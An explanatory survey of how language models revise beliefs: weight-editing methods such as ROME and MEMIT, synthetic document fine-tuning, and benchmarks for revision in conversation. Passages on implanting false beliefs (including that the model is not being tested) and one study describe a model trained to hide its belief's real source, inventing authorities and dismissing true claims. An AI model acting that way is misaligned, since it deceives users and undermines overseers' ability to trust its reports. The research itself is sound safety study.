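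Suppose keys had only two numbers, with (1, 0) for the Space Needle and (0.6, 0.8) for another Seattle landmark, Pike Place Market. If *u* is (1, 0), the fraction for the market is 0.6, so the market also gets 60% of the change toward London. If *u* is (0.8, −0.6), the fraction is zero and the edit doesn't affect the market. ROME chooses *u* from statistics about the keys in a large sample of text, so that an edit disturbs typical keys as little as possible. Real keys have thousands of numbers, but a model stores many more facts than that, so some overlap is unavoidable.

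The formula also explains why an edit may not update the beliefs that follow from the new fact. A belief changes if the model retrieves it with a key that overlaps with *u*, whether or not it is logically connected to the new fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* acknowledges that even a fact and its reversal, such as "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", need separate edits.

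ROME edits one fact at a time. Later in 2022, Meng and colleagues extended it to thousands of facts with MEMIT, which computes a key and a value for each new fact, then changes several layers to fit the new and old pairs as closely as possible. These changes are a compromise, so they may not fit every new fact exactly.

### Testing the consequences of an edit

Early tests measured whether an edited model gave the new answer, including when the question was reworded, and whether its answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. Two benchmarks from 2023 added questions about the consequences of an edit. RippleEdits, by Roi Cohen and colleagues, contains about 5,000 edits. For example, a model edited to say that Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp should also say that he is the brother of Lily-Rose Depp, and it should still identify her as Johnny Depp's daughter. MQuAKE, by Zexuan Zhong and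 colleagues, contains questions that combine an edited fact with others. A model edited to say that Rishi Sunak is the British prime minister should also change its answer about who is married to the prime minister.

On both benchmarks, the editing methods of the time often produced the new fact but missed its consequences. On RippleEdits, putting the new fact in the model's context worked better than changing its weights.

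Earlier tests also overstated how often models learned the new facts themselves. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six editing methods on questions that a model had answered wrongly, drawn from three standard question-answering datasets. The methods succeeded about 96% of the time in the older kind of test, but averaged 38.5% when Llama 2 had to answer as it would for a user.

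The older tests gave models part of the answer. They replaced each token the model wrote with the correct one before it produced the next, so an early mistake couldn't spoil the rest of the answer as it usually would. They also stopped after as many tokens as the correct answer contains. Without that cutoff, edited models often kept going. One model answered a question about April Fools' Day with the expected "April 1st" and then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". On Llama 3, ROME's success rate was 95% when the test cut the answer off at the right length and 48% when the model ended the answer itself.

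### What happens after many edits

A model in use would need new edits all the time, so Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits in a row, using questions that all three of their models had got wrong before editing. The table shows their results for Llama 3. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, while WISE and GRACE store new facts in extra components and leave the original weights unchanged.

| Method | One edit, older test | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 edits, realistic test | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
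|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100% | 56.0% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 7.2% | 10.4% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 100% |

ROME and MEMIT, the best methods for a single edit, destroyed the model. GRACE did no damage but rarely applied the new facts. MEMIT did better when it made all the edits at once, but fewer than 30% of them worked. In a smaller test with five batches of 20 edits, each new batch erased some of the earlier edits, and the new edits became less successful.

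Under the AGM postulate of vacuity, a believer who learns something compatible with their old beliefs keeps all of them. Most of these edits were unrelated, but each one damaged the others because they all changed the same weights.

Newer methods hold up much better. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traced the collapse to a few directions in each weight matrix that most strongly influence its output. A model's general abilities depend on these directions, and repeated edits gradually disrupt them. The paper's method, REVIVE, protects the directions and preserved much more of the models' abilities in tests with up to 20,000 edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the editing methods that still work after many edits all rescale each update using running statistics from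 earlier ones. Without this step, performance collapsed at once. *HiEdit* (2026) edits different layers for different facts. In the paper's examples, both early and recent edits still worked after 20,000 changes, when competing methods often produced broken text.

The method in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) is less durable. Its score on Llama 3.1 fell from 67.3% after 20 consecutive edits to 59.2% after 40.

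*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) gives an algorithm for making edits one after another that produces exactly the same model as making them all at once. This removes the damage caused by sequential editing. But it also means that the order of the edits no longer matters, whereas in belief revision a later report normally overrides an earlier one that contradicts it. A program that edits the same fact twice would presumably have to remove the old version from its list of edits first.

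Most of this progress has been in making edits last and keeping the model working afterwards. An edited model can meet both goals and still not draw the right conclusions from its new beliefs.

### An artificial world with exact answers

The right conclusions are often unclear. If a model learns that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate, it should change its estimate of the chance that the species is venomous, but even zoologists might disagree about how much. Hase and colleagues avoided this difficulty by building an artificial world in which they could calculate the correct answer.

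Hase and colleagues took 100,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and used them to generate a text of 204 million tokens in simple sentences such as "Arthur Green occupation architect". Some of the facts depend on others. Where people studied affects their likely occupation, and an athlete's position affects their likely team. Some sentences contain errors, but at least six of the ten basic sentences about each fact give the main answer, so the text supports degrees of belief and not just certainties. They trained a small language model with 83 million weights on this text until it had memorized more than 90% of the facts.

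They compared the model with an ideal reasoner that follows the laws of probability. The reasoner counts the sentences that support each possible answer, starting from one imaginary observation of every answer so that none has a probability of zero. An edit adds enough new observations to give the edited fact a probability of at least 95%. For a downstream fact, such as an occupation, the reasoner uses the formula

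*p*(*o*<sub>d</sub> | *s*, *r*<sub>d</sub>) = Σ<sub>*o*<sub>u</sub></sub> *p*(*o*<sub>d</sub> | *r*<sub>d</sub>, *r*<sub>u</sub>, *o*<sub>u</sub>) × *p*(*o*<sub>u</sub> | *s*, *r*<sub>u</sub>)

Here *s* is the person, *r*<sub>d</sub> is the downstream relation (occupation), and *o*<sub>d</sub> is a possible occupation. The upstream relation *r*<sub>u</sub> is the place of education, and *o*<sub>u</sub> ranges over the possible places. For each place, the formula multiplies the chance that people who studied there have the occupation by the chance that this person studied there, then adds up the results.

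One of the 5,000 test edits changed Grace Stone Coates's place of education from an institution listed as "scions" to San Salvador University. The probabilities below are invented to show how the formula works.

| | Hollywood producer | Politician |
|---|---|---|
| Chance for people from the old institution | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Chance for people from San Salvador University | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Coates before the edit (90% old, 10% new) | 0.64 | 0.17 |
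| Coates after the edit (5% old, 95% new) | 0.13 | 0.77 |

The ideal reasoner therefore changes its answer about Grace Stone Coates's occupation from producer to politician. The edited language model gave a high probability to San Salvador University, as requested, but did not change the occupation to politician. It did not even rate the sentence "Grace Stone Coates educated at San Salvador University" as true.

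The same thing happened almost every time. The next table shows how often the language model's answers matched the ideal reasoner's after edits that should have changed a downstream answer.

| Question about | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The downstream fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
| The same relation for another subject | 91% | 90% |
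| The downstream relation for another subject | 98% | 98% |

The model kept its old answer after the edit made that answer wrong, so the fall in downstream accuracy from 97% to 1% doesn't mean that the edit erased its knowledge of people's occupations. A separate set of edits supports this reading. Those edits corrected facts that the model had failed to learn, and downstream accuracy hardly changed, falling from 100% to 97%.

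Hase and colleagues also measured logical coherence. A model should give a fact the same probability as a sentence saying that the fact is true, but the average gap between the two probabilities grew from 0.40 to 0.52 across all the edits. Since the gap was already large before editing, the editing method does not explain all of the incoherence. The model had memorized sentences containing "true", "not", "and" and "or" without learning what these words mean.

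Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better. They also tried only one editing method, a kind of fine-tuning that, like ROME, makes rank-one changes to MLP modules. The experiment is still a harder test than most because some of the consequences it covers are only probable, while those in RippleEdits and MQuAKE are certain.

### Problems that the classical theory already had

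The experiment is part of a longer critique in which Hase and colleagues list twelve open problems with model editing. Anyone who has worked on belief revision would recognize several of them.

Suppose a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from some third country, and logic alone doesn't determine which. Ordinary edits raise the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, it isn't clear where a model should say the prime minister lives. If a benchmark allows only one correct answer per question, its designers have to leave such edits out or pick an answer arbitrarily.

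The right conclusion to draw from new evidence also depends on background beliefs, which Hase and colleagues illustrate with an old puzzle about ravens. Someone has seen every object in the world except one, and every raven so far was black. If the last object is a green apple, they can be certain that all ravens are black. If billions of objects were still unseen, the same apple would be almost no evidence for this. A strange answer after an edit may therefore be a failure of revision or a reasonable conclusion from a background belief that nobody checked. Hase and colleagues know of no earlier editing study that took a model's background beliefs into account.

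An edit also comes without a source. A person who heard that the Space Needle was in London would want to know who said so, but an editing program receives only the sentence and has to make the model accept it. This is the AGM success postulate in its strictest form. Developers may want this for their own corrections, while hoping that the model will resist false claims from users and attempts to train away its safeguards. Non-prioritized revision can distinguish these cases, but only if someone supplies the source of each claim. A model can also simulate different speakers, and without context it is unclear which of them the edit is supposed to change.

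Finally, keeping beliefs coherent takes computation. An agent that worked out every consequence of every surprising observation would never get anything else done, and people sensibly stop after a while. Editing methods of the time usually made no more than 20 to 40 small adjustments to the weights, and researchers compared them without giving each method the same amount of computation. A method that searched for affected beliefs would take longer, so to compare methods fairly, researchers would have to consider whether the extra coherence justified the extra time.

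### Training on documents from another world

Synthetic document fine-tuning changes a model's beliefs through further training instead of a small, precise edit. Developers use a language model to generate thousands of articles, textbook passages and other texts that take a new fact for granted, then train the target model on them as if they were ordinary pre-training text. Safety researchers use the technique to implant false beliefs, for instance that nobody is testing the model, so that they can study how it behaves.

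Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, examined how deeply a model believes what it learns in this way. Their main subject was Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights. They implanted 24 false facts, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F and not 350°F, and compared three methods:

- A system prompt, the best of 20 that another model wrote to be as convincing as possible.
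- AlphaEdit, a more recent relative of ROME and MEMIT.
- Training on 40,000 synthetic documents, about 20 million tokens per fact, mixed with ordinary web pages.

The researchers define a deep belief as one that affects related tasks, survives challenges and resembles the model's genuine knowledge in its activations. To test the effect on related tasks, they asked for outputs such as code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Prompted models and models trained on documents usually answered in line with the false temperature, but models edited with AlphaEdit mostly didn't. The comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because each "fact" was a detailed story that the researchers had to cut into single sentences. However, using many more rewritten versions of each sentence did not consistently help.

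Prompted models also often abandoned the false fact when told to reason from first principles or when a second model argued against it. The models trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. Longer reasoning made no consistent difference. In one case, a reasoning model's output mentioned that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

Implanted beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were weaker. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to find what was wrong with a text. Ordinary truth probes classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. When Slocum and colleagues trained probes specifically to find implanted falsehoods, the probes identified most of them, except the most plausible ones. The researchers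 warn that this does not prove that the model disbelieves the claims, because a probe may detect some other trace of the training documents.

The variety of the documents made the difference. When the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but replaced the varied texts with paraphrases of one description, the models answered direct questions just as well but applied the fact much less in other contexts. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes a related method that presents each new fact in a story and trains the model on questions that take several steps to answer. On questions from MQuAKE, earlier edits faded only slightly over five rounds, and the model's score on a general exam did not fall.

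### Side effects of implanted facts

Training on one subject makes a model bring it up too often. Slocum and colleagues taught a model that the drug Relyvrio had succeeded in its trials. When a user asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, the model put the trial results into the plot. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data and marking the synthetic documents with a special prefix reduced this problem.

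The opposite failure is also common. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, a set of notes from 2026, Axel Højmark and Jérémy Scheurer of the AI safety organization Apollo Research report that their models could state an implanted fact when asked but ignored it while working on a task. Writing documents that resembled the task helped. A general statement that European regulators prefer cautious programming might not affect how a model rewrites TypeScript code, while documents about what those regulators require of TypeScript code would. The training also harmed some models. Between 2% and 10% of the answers from gpt-oss-120b could trail off into gibberish.

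*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) describes a stranger side effect, which it calls reality drift. Synthetic documents often mention invented companies and people, and models trained on them became more likely to treat other invented things as real. Before training, Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance of being real. After training on documents unrelated to the film, it gave 53%. For Harry Potter, the figure rose from 1% to 55%.

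They suspected that the damage came from disturbing a finished chatbot rather than from the new belief itself. They trained the earlier, pre-trained version of the model on the documents, recorded how its weights changed, and added the same changes to the finished version. The table shows the results of this method, called grafting, for five false claims. All scores are out of 100. The model estimates the chance that each thing is real, and the third column shows the gap between its average estimates for real and made-up things. The last column measures how firmly the model prefers one option to another across 500 items.

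| Version of the model | Belief in the false claims | General ability | Real versus made-up | Firmness of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| Documents, finished model | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 | 33.1 |
| Documents, grafted | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

The second row is a fair comparison because Nutter and colleagues chose the point in training where the belief was about as strong as in the grafted model. Grafting avoided most of the damage. A model can therefore acquire a false belief without losing much else, although the usual method of implanting one changes far more than the belief. In harder cases, where the aim was to give the model a hidden habit, grafting sometimes had a weaker effect, especially in Llama.

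### Revising beliefs or learning more text

Models trained on documents come closer to rational revision than models edited with ROME, since they apply the new fact to related questions and treat the old one as false. But much of the revision is already in the documents. Slocum and colleagues start from a description several paragraphs long, which includes background, supporting arguments and likely implications. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, the description can specify whether the year has a different length. Its writer thus chooses one of the many possible worlds before training starts, and a model that answers correctly about the year may have read the answer rather than inferred it.

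An edited belief does seem to affect some more distant conclusions. The belief about gravity also affected a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But a model that had really replaced one law with another would not use the new law in calculations and reject it when proofreading. Apollo Research's experience also fits the view that a model learns to associate a fact with certain kinds of text and uses the fact when it processes such text.

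Hase and colleagues give a general reason to doubt that a model will adjust related beliefs after an edit. Pre-training uses a fixed collection of text, and fine-tuning rewards answers against a fixed set of ratings. Neither requires a model to take in new information and revise its other beliefs, so it may not have learned to do so. They mention one piece of evidence against this view, that models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved informative.

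In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (November 2026) tried to teach such a procedure directly. They trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, with a marked statement of the fact before each document. They then put a fact the model had never seen in the same place in its prompt. They counted a success when the model acted on the fact and did not mention the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the success rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

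This is more like revision than training on one fact at a time, because the model has to work out the implications of a statement that no document has explained. On questions about causes and rough estimates, the model came close to models trained separately on each fact. The statement is also easy to retract. With the training settings Sutradhar and Roger chose, the model did not believe the false fact when the prompt omitted the statement, so the statement works much like an assumption in de Kleer's system. The belief was weaker than an ordinary implanted one when users argued against it. The main tests used a small model, Qwen3-8B.

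Sutradhar and Roger's measure of success creates a problem for honesty, because it counted any mention of the model's actual reason for the belief as a failure. That reason is the statement in its prompt, which a truth maintenance system would record as the justification. In a further stage of training, they rewarded the model for leaving it out. Even before that stage, the model sometimes invented authorities to support the false claim and dismissed the true one as outdated. They warn that the extra training may have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt without making it believe the claim any more firmly. They also searched the model's activations for words such as "false" and "wrong" and found almost none. This suggests that the model was not internally rejecting the claim, but it does not show that the model had good reasons to accept it.

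## Tests of how models revise beliefs in a conversation

Sutradhar and Roger could retract a fact by leaving it out of the prompt. In a conversation, a statement the user takes back stays in the context, along with any answers that relied on it. The model has to stop using text it can still read, without any change to its weights or a separate record of reasons. To test this, researchers ask a question, add or withdraw some information, and ask again.

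### Conditions that cast doubt on a conclusion

*Belief Revision: The Adaptability of Large Language Models Reasoning* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) introduced Belief-R, an early test of this kind. The test adapts an experiment on human reasoning that Ruth Byrne published in 1989. The model first reads that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. It should conclude that she will study late.

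A third premise then follows in one of two versions. The first links her studying late to the library staying open. Most people see this as a further requirement, so the expected answer becomes that she may or may not study late. The second links her studying late to having textbooks to read, which only adds another possible reason, so the first conclusion stands.

The test has 1,074 questions on which the model should update its answer and 670 on which it should keep it. The main score averages the model's accuracy on the two groups. Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models, and many of the smaller ones almost never updated their answers. The eight largest, which included GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, did better, but even the best scored only about 50%. A program that always kept its first conclusion would also score 50%, because it would get all of the second group right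 and none of the first.

Models that were better at updating were usually worse at keeping an answer that was still correct. They seem to have differed mostly in how readily they gave up a conclusion, and less in how well they recognized when to do so. Asking them to reason step by step made little difference.

However, the expected answers are disputable. The question asks what necessarily follows from the premises, and in classical logic an extra premise never removes a conclusion. The premise about opening hours doesn't contradict anything, so the AGM postulate of vacuity also implies that the model should keep its conclusion. The expected answer makes sense if the first premise is a default, like those in Doyle's system. A model that never updates may therefore be bad at interpreting everyday conversation, or it may be taking the question literally.

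### Turning the postulates into questions

*AGM-Bench* (2026) tests directly whether models satisfy the AGM postulates, using 2,400 artificial scenarios. Such a test can give a model some beliefs, add new information and check its answers. The table illustrates the six requirements for a single change with invented examples, in which the model starts with the beliefs that a shop is open and that a museum is free on Mondays.

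| Requirement | New information | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The shop is closed | Accept that the shop is closed |
| Consistency | The shop is closed | Stop affirming that it is open |
| Extensionality | The shop is closed and the street is empty, in either order | Give the same answers for both orders |
| Vacuity | The shop sells bread | Keep all its old beliefs |
| Inclusion | The shop sells bread | Add nothing that does not follow, such as that the shop sells cakes |
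| "Preservation" | The shop is closed | Still believe that the museum is free on Mondays |

The benchmark also covers Darwiche and Pearl's postulates for repeated revision.

*AGM-Bench* uses "preservation" differently from textbooks. *Revisable Justified Belief* (2015) treats it as another name for vacuity, which protects old beliefs only when the new information contradicts none of them. *AGM-Bench* lists the two separately and uses "preservation" to mean that unrelated beliefs stay stable even when there is a contradiction. The AGM postulates don't require this, since full meet revision satisfies all eight and still discards unrelated beliefs.

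*AGM-Bench* also describes the inclusion postulate as minimal change. The textbook postulate sets no limit when new information contradicts an old belief, because adding the information without removing anything would entail every statement, so any revised set of beliefs satisfies the postulate. A model can therefore change far too many of its beliefs without violating an AGM postulate.

The seven models tested included o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models from early 2025. All seven usually accepted the new information and avoided contradictions, but they systematically failed on inclusion and preservation. Over a series of revisions, they held on to retracted information and gave up beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. The reasoning models handled single revisions better than ordinary chat models, but they deteriorated faster over successive revisions.

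A program that looked only for contradictions would have missed much of this, because someone who learns that the shop is closed and then forgets that the museum is free on Mondays still has consistent beliefs.

### Withdrawing a reason without withdrawing the conclusion

When one reason for a conclusion disappears, another may remain, as the lights did in the shop example.

Earlier tests removed premises but left out cases where the correct answer stays the same. In *ReviseQA* (2025), Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona add and remove facts and rules over several turns, and report that models often fail to stay logically consistent as they update. In *DeltaLogic* (2026), Dhanda makes a small edit to the premises of puzzles from the FOLIO and ProofWriter collections and asks whether the earlier conclusion should change. But Park, Lim and Choi point out in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*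 (November 2026) that removals in *ReviseQA* always change the correct answer, and that loss of support in *DeltaLogic* always makes it "unknown". On these tests, a model that gave up its answer whenever a premise was removed would always be right to do so.

Park and colleagues therefore paired cases in which the answer should change with cases in which it should stay the same. In their simplest task, a model must choose among three candidates, picking the one with priority or, if none has priority, the one with the highest score. The user then withdraws the priority and repeats the question.

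| Case | Scores | Answer while B has priority | Answer after the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer should stay | A: 7, B: 9, C: 5 | B | B |
| The answer should change | A: 9, B: 7, C: 5 | B | A |

In the first case, Doyle's system would hold two justifications for "choose B". One has B's priority on its IN-list. The other has B's top score on its IN-list and "somebody has priority" on its OUT-list. Withdrawing the priority makes the first justification invalid and the second valid, so "choose B" stays IN.

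The test covered ten open-weight models: three sizes each of Qwen3 and Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B. The largest has 32 billion parameters, so the results do not show how the strongest current models would perform. Before the withdrawal, the models answered almost every question correctly. Afterwards, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7% of the time when it should have stayed the same.

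Results varied widely around the average of 46.7%. Qwen3-32B kept the correct answer in 97.8% of cases and Llama 3.1 in 91.1%, while Qwen3-14B kept it in 17.1% and both OLMo models in less than 1%.

Some of the written explanations indicate what went wrong. In one example, S had priority and a score of 837, while X scored 774 and U scored 701. After the user withdrew S's priority, Gemma 3 27B correctly stated that the highest score now decides, but named X as the highest scorer. It had removed S from consideration instead of removing only its priority. When the scores of S and X are swapped, the same mistake leads to the right answer, so the 93.1% probably includes some correct answers that resulted from this mistake.

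### From candidates to logic puzzles

Park and colleagues adapted three existing puzzle collections in the same way. In bAbI, a model reads reports of people's movements and answers where someone is. If the reports say that Mary went to the kitchen and then to the garden, withdrawing the second report changes the answer from the garden to the kitchen, but withdrawing the first doesn't change it. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, the model judges whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown given some premises.

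ProofWriter is the closest match to the shop example. For example, Anne is blue and kind, blue people are quiet, and kind people are quiet, so two independent reasons support the conclusion that Anne is quiet. Each conclusion in the test has one to three sets of facts and rules that are each enough to prove it. A withdrawal removes three items, which either leaves at least one set intact or breaks them all. The sets are kernels in Hansson's sense, so a withdrawal that breaks them all does what a kernel contraction would do.

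The table gives average accuracy over the ten models. For the columns on reasoning, the models wrote a short explanation before their second answer.

| Task | Before the withdrawal | Should stay: direct | Should stay: with reasoning | Should change: direct | Should change: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100.0% | 46.7% | 74.5% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 79.8% | 56.4% | 80.1% |
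| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 53.5% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 42.3% | 58.4% |

When the answer should stay the same, accuracy without reasoning on FOLIO and ProofWriter was below the 33% expected from random guessing among three answers, partly because the models often got the original question wrong. But on FOLIO, they were more accurate after a change than before it. The correct answer after a change on FOLIO is always "unknown", so the models may have switched to "unknown" whenever the user withdrew something. The FOLIO figures are also less reliable than figures from 500 independent pairs of test cases would be, because the 500 pairs are variations on only 24 puzzles.

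When the answer should stay the same, reasoning helped in every task, but the size of the gain varied. On the candidates task, it raised Qwen3-14B's score from 17.1% to 97.5% but Mistral's only from 5.4% to 9.0%. With reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, which scored almost perfectly on that task, kept the right answer in only 48.8% of ProofWriter cases.

In one of those cases, the premises are that a bald eagle is blue, that it is big, and that if it is big it is blue. The user withdraws the first premise. The other two still imply that the eagle is blue, but all five models whose explanations appear in the paper answered "unknown" or "false". Llama 3.1 found the remaining rule but overlooked that the eagle was still big. When the user withdrew the rule as well, Qwen3-32B correctly explained that it could no longer derive that the eagle was blue, then answered "false". That answer confuses contraction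 with revision, or in Doyle's terms, OUT with false. Park and colleagues chose this example because so many models failed on it, so it doesn't show how common these mistakes are.

### Instructions and training

Adding instructions hardly helped. Park and colleagues tested five of the models with added instructions, some of which told them to judge from the remaining evidence and keep the earlier answer if it was still supported. Across the four tasks, these specific instructions improved accuracy by 3.2 points when the answer should stay the same, compared with 1.4 points for general advice to be careful. On the candidates task, the gains were 8.6 points for the specific instructions and 7.0 for the general advice, so most of the effect there may have come from giving the model any extra instruction.

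Fine-tuning the same five models on 500 to 1,000 examples of a task, half of each kind, worked much better. The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, when the answer should stay the same.

| Test | Trained on the same task | Trained only on candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 44.5 | |
| bAbI | 31.5 | 5.8 |
| FOLIO | 36.1 | 6.0 |
| ProofWriter | 53.2 | 2.0 |

Average accuracy also rose when the answer should change, so the models hadn't just learned to stick to their first answer. But little of the improvement carried over to other tasks, and Llama 3.1 became 10.8 points worse on FOLIO after training on puzzles about candidates. The models seem to have learned mostly how to handle one kind of puzzle, whereas a truth maintenance system applies the same procedure whether the puzzle is about candidates, eagles or shops.

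Park and colleagues also tested whether the models relied too much on their own earlier answer. They kept the last position in the text, from which the model predicts its reply, from drawing directly on that answer. On the candidates task, this raised accuracy by only 0.9 points in cases where the answer should stay the same. Blocking the original evidence lowered that accuracy by 12.3 points. The cause of the errors remains uncertain, because the other tasks showed no consistent pattern and information could still reach the reply by other routes.

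### Keeping, correcting and ignoring information

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced BeliefTrack, a test in which the model has to list, after each message, every hypothesis that still fits the evidence.

In one of the two tasks, the hypotheses are rules about three numbers. Suppose there are three possible rules: the numbers rise, their sum is above 10, or the largest is at most 5 more than the smallest. The model learns that 4, 5, 6 follows the hidden rule, which fits all three. It then learns that 1, 2, 3 does not follow the rule, which leaves only the rule about the sum. BeliefTrack tests three abilities from a point like this:

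- Keeping the list unchanged. The news that 2, 3, 4 does not follow the rule fits what the model already knows.
- Revising the list after a correction. If 1, 2, 3 did follow the rule after all, the model has to reject the rule about the sum and restore the two it had ruled out.
- Ignoring messages that are not evidence, such as an expert's assurance that the numbers must rise.

The other task is to find faults in a circuit from instrument readings, much like the problem de Kleer designed his system to solve. In both tasks, a program can work out the correct list exactly.

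In a pilot test on 135 rule problems with irrelevant messages, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus had error rates between 20% and 46.7%. The main experiments used two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen2.5-7B had failure rates of 97% to 99%, and the results for Qwen3.5-9B are below. Each case ran three times and counted as a failure if any run failed, so the rates are higher than single-attempt rates would be.

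| Qwen3.5-9B | Rules: keep | Rules: correct | Rules: ignore | Circuits: keep | Circuits: correct | Circuits: ignore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 47.0% | 60.0% | 83.7% | 43.2% | 62.7% | 95.4% |
| Instructions in the prompt | 49.0% | 69.0% | 81.4% | 47.4% | 63.5% | 81.4% |
| Trained on rules | 6.0% | 8.0% | 18.6% | 20.0% | 21.4% | 34.9% |
| Trained on circuits | 31.0% | 34.0% | 41.9% | 12.1% | 15.9% | 16.3% |

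The prompt described the whole procedure, including how to restore hypotheses after a correction, but it made some failures more common. Training used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and is rewarded for good ones. The reward was the number of hypotheses in both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number in either. Listing two hypotheses when only one of them is possible therefore earns half the full reward.

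Training reduced failure rates by an average of 70.9% across both models and both tasks. The models also became much better at ignoring irrelevant messages, even though the training included no such messages. Their scores on two general exams barely changed. Training carried over between tasks better than in Park and colleagues' study, but the transfer was less demanding. The rule and circuit tasks both require the model to cross hypotheses off a list, while Park and colleagues' tasks, choosing a candidate and checking a proof, have little in common.

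Xu and colleagues also asked the models to rank all the hypotheses. Sometimes an untrained model ranked a correct hypothesis first but left it out of its list.

### Equal beliefs that respond differently to evidence

All these tests compare a model's answers with the correct ones at particular moments. But two people can agree now and disagree after seeing the same new evidence. Someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen 20 heads in 40 may both estimate a 50% chance of heads. If 12 of the next 16 tosses are heads, the first person should raise their estimate much more.

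Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested this in November 2026 on nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion weights, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Their standard was an ideal observer who starts with no preference among the coin's possible biases. After *k* heads in *n* tosses, this observer gives the next toss a probability of heads of

*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

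Both people start at 0.5. After the 16 new tosses, the first reaches 14/20 = 0.70 and the second only 33/58 ≈ 0.57.

Li and colleagues call the number of new tosses that an old belief is worth its weight. To measure it, they varied the share of heads in the old evidence, π, and in the new evidence, κ, and fitted the model's final estimate to

*p* = *c* + *a*π + *S*κ

Here *a* is the influence of the old evidence, *S* is the influence of the new evidence, and *c* is a constant. After *m* new tosses, the weight of the old belief, measured in tosses, is *ma*/*S*. For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, *a* is 64/82 and *S* is 16/82, so the weight is 64. If a model had an *a* of 0.5 and an *S* of 0.4 after the same 16 new tosses, the weight would be 20.

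The models received the old evidence either as a full sequence of heads and tails or as a summary of the totals. Both contain the same information about the coin, so 64 tosses should have a weight of 64 in either form. Depending on the model, their weight was between 20 and 53 as a sequence and between 9 and 151 as a summary. The largest model was no closer to 64 than the smallest. The three smallest models gave a summary the weight of a few dozen tosses whether it reported 8 tosses or 64.

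The wording of the question also affected the estimate. When a source had stated the chance of heads, new tosses had no effect under one wording. Under another wording with the same correct answer, the stated chance carried as much weight as 54 tosses.

The models revised their beliefs differently after receiving the same evidence in two forms, whereas Abe and Bob, in the example, had different basic beliefs. The AGM postulate of extensionality rules out a similar dependence on wording.

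Li and colleagues argue that the models keep an answer but not the evidence behind it, and work out its weight again from whatever text they can reread. Two further results support this. When the researchers installed an estimate by altering a model's activations rather than through text, 16 new tosses erased it in the two smallest models, but a neutral passage of the same length did not. When a model first wrote down the totals in its reasoning, 64 tosses carried the weight of between 58 and 67 in either form. Written totals therefore made revision more orderly, but the answer followed them even when the model had miscounted.

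### Evidence and opinion

Every toss in these coin experiments is reliable evidence, but a user's remark might be evidence, an opinion or an attempt at persuasion. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) distinguishes revision, in which new evidence changes a belief, from drift, in which pressure changes it. The paper is concerned with users whose views shift because a chatbot keeps nudging them, but the same distinction applies when a model adopts a user's opinion because the user repeats it.

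Their benchmark contains 2,400 simulated histories of 10 to 50 conversations about health, politics, personal values and products. A model reads a conversation and estimates the user's current views. One measure is the share of conversations with new evidence that noticeably change the estimate, minus the share of conversations without new evidence that do. When the models could consult earlier conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63, GPT-4o 0.42 and Llama 3 8B 0.19. The other models tested were Llama 3 70B, Mistral Large and two versions of Gemini 1.5. All seven are now old.

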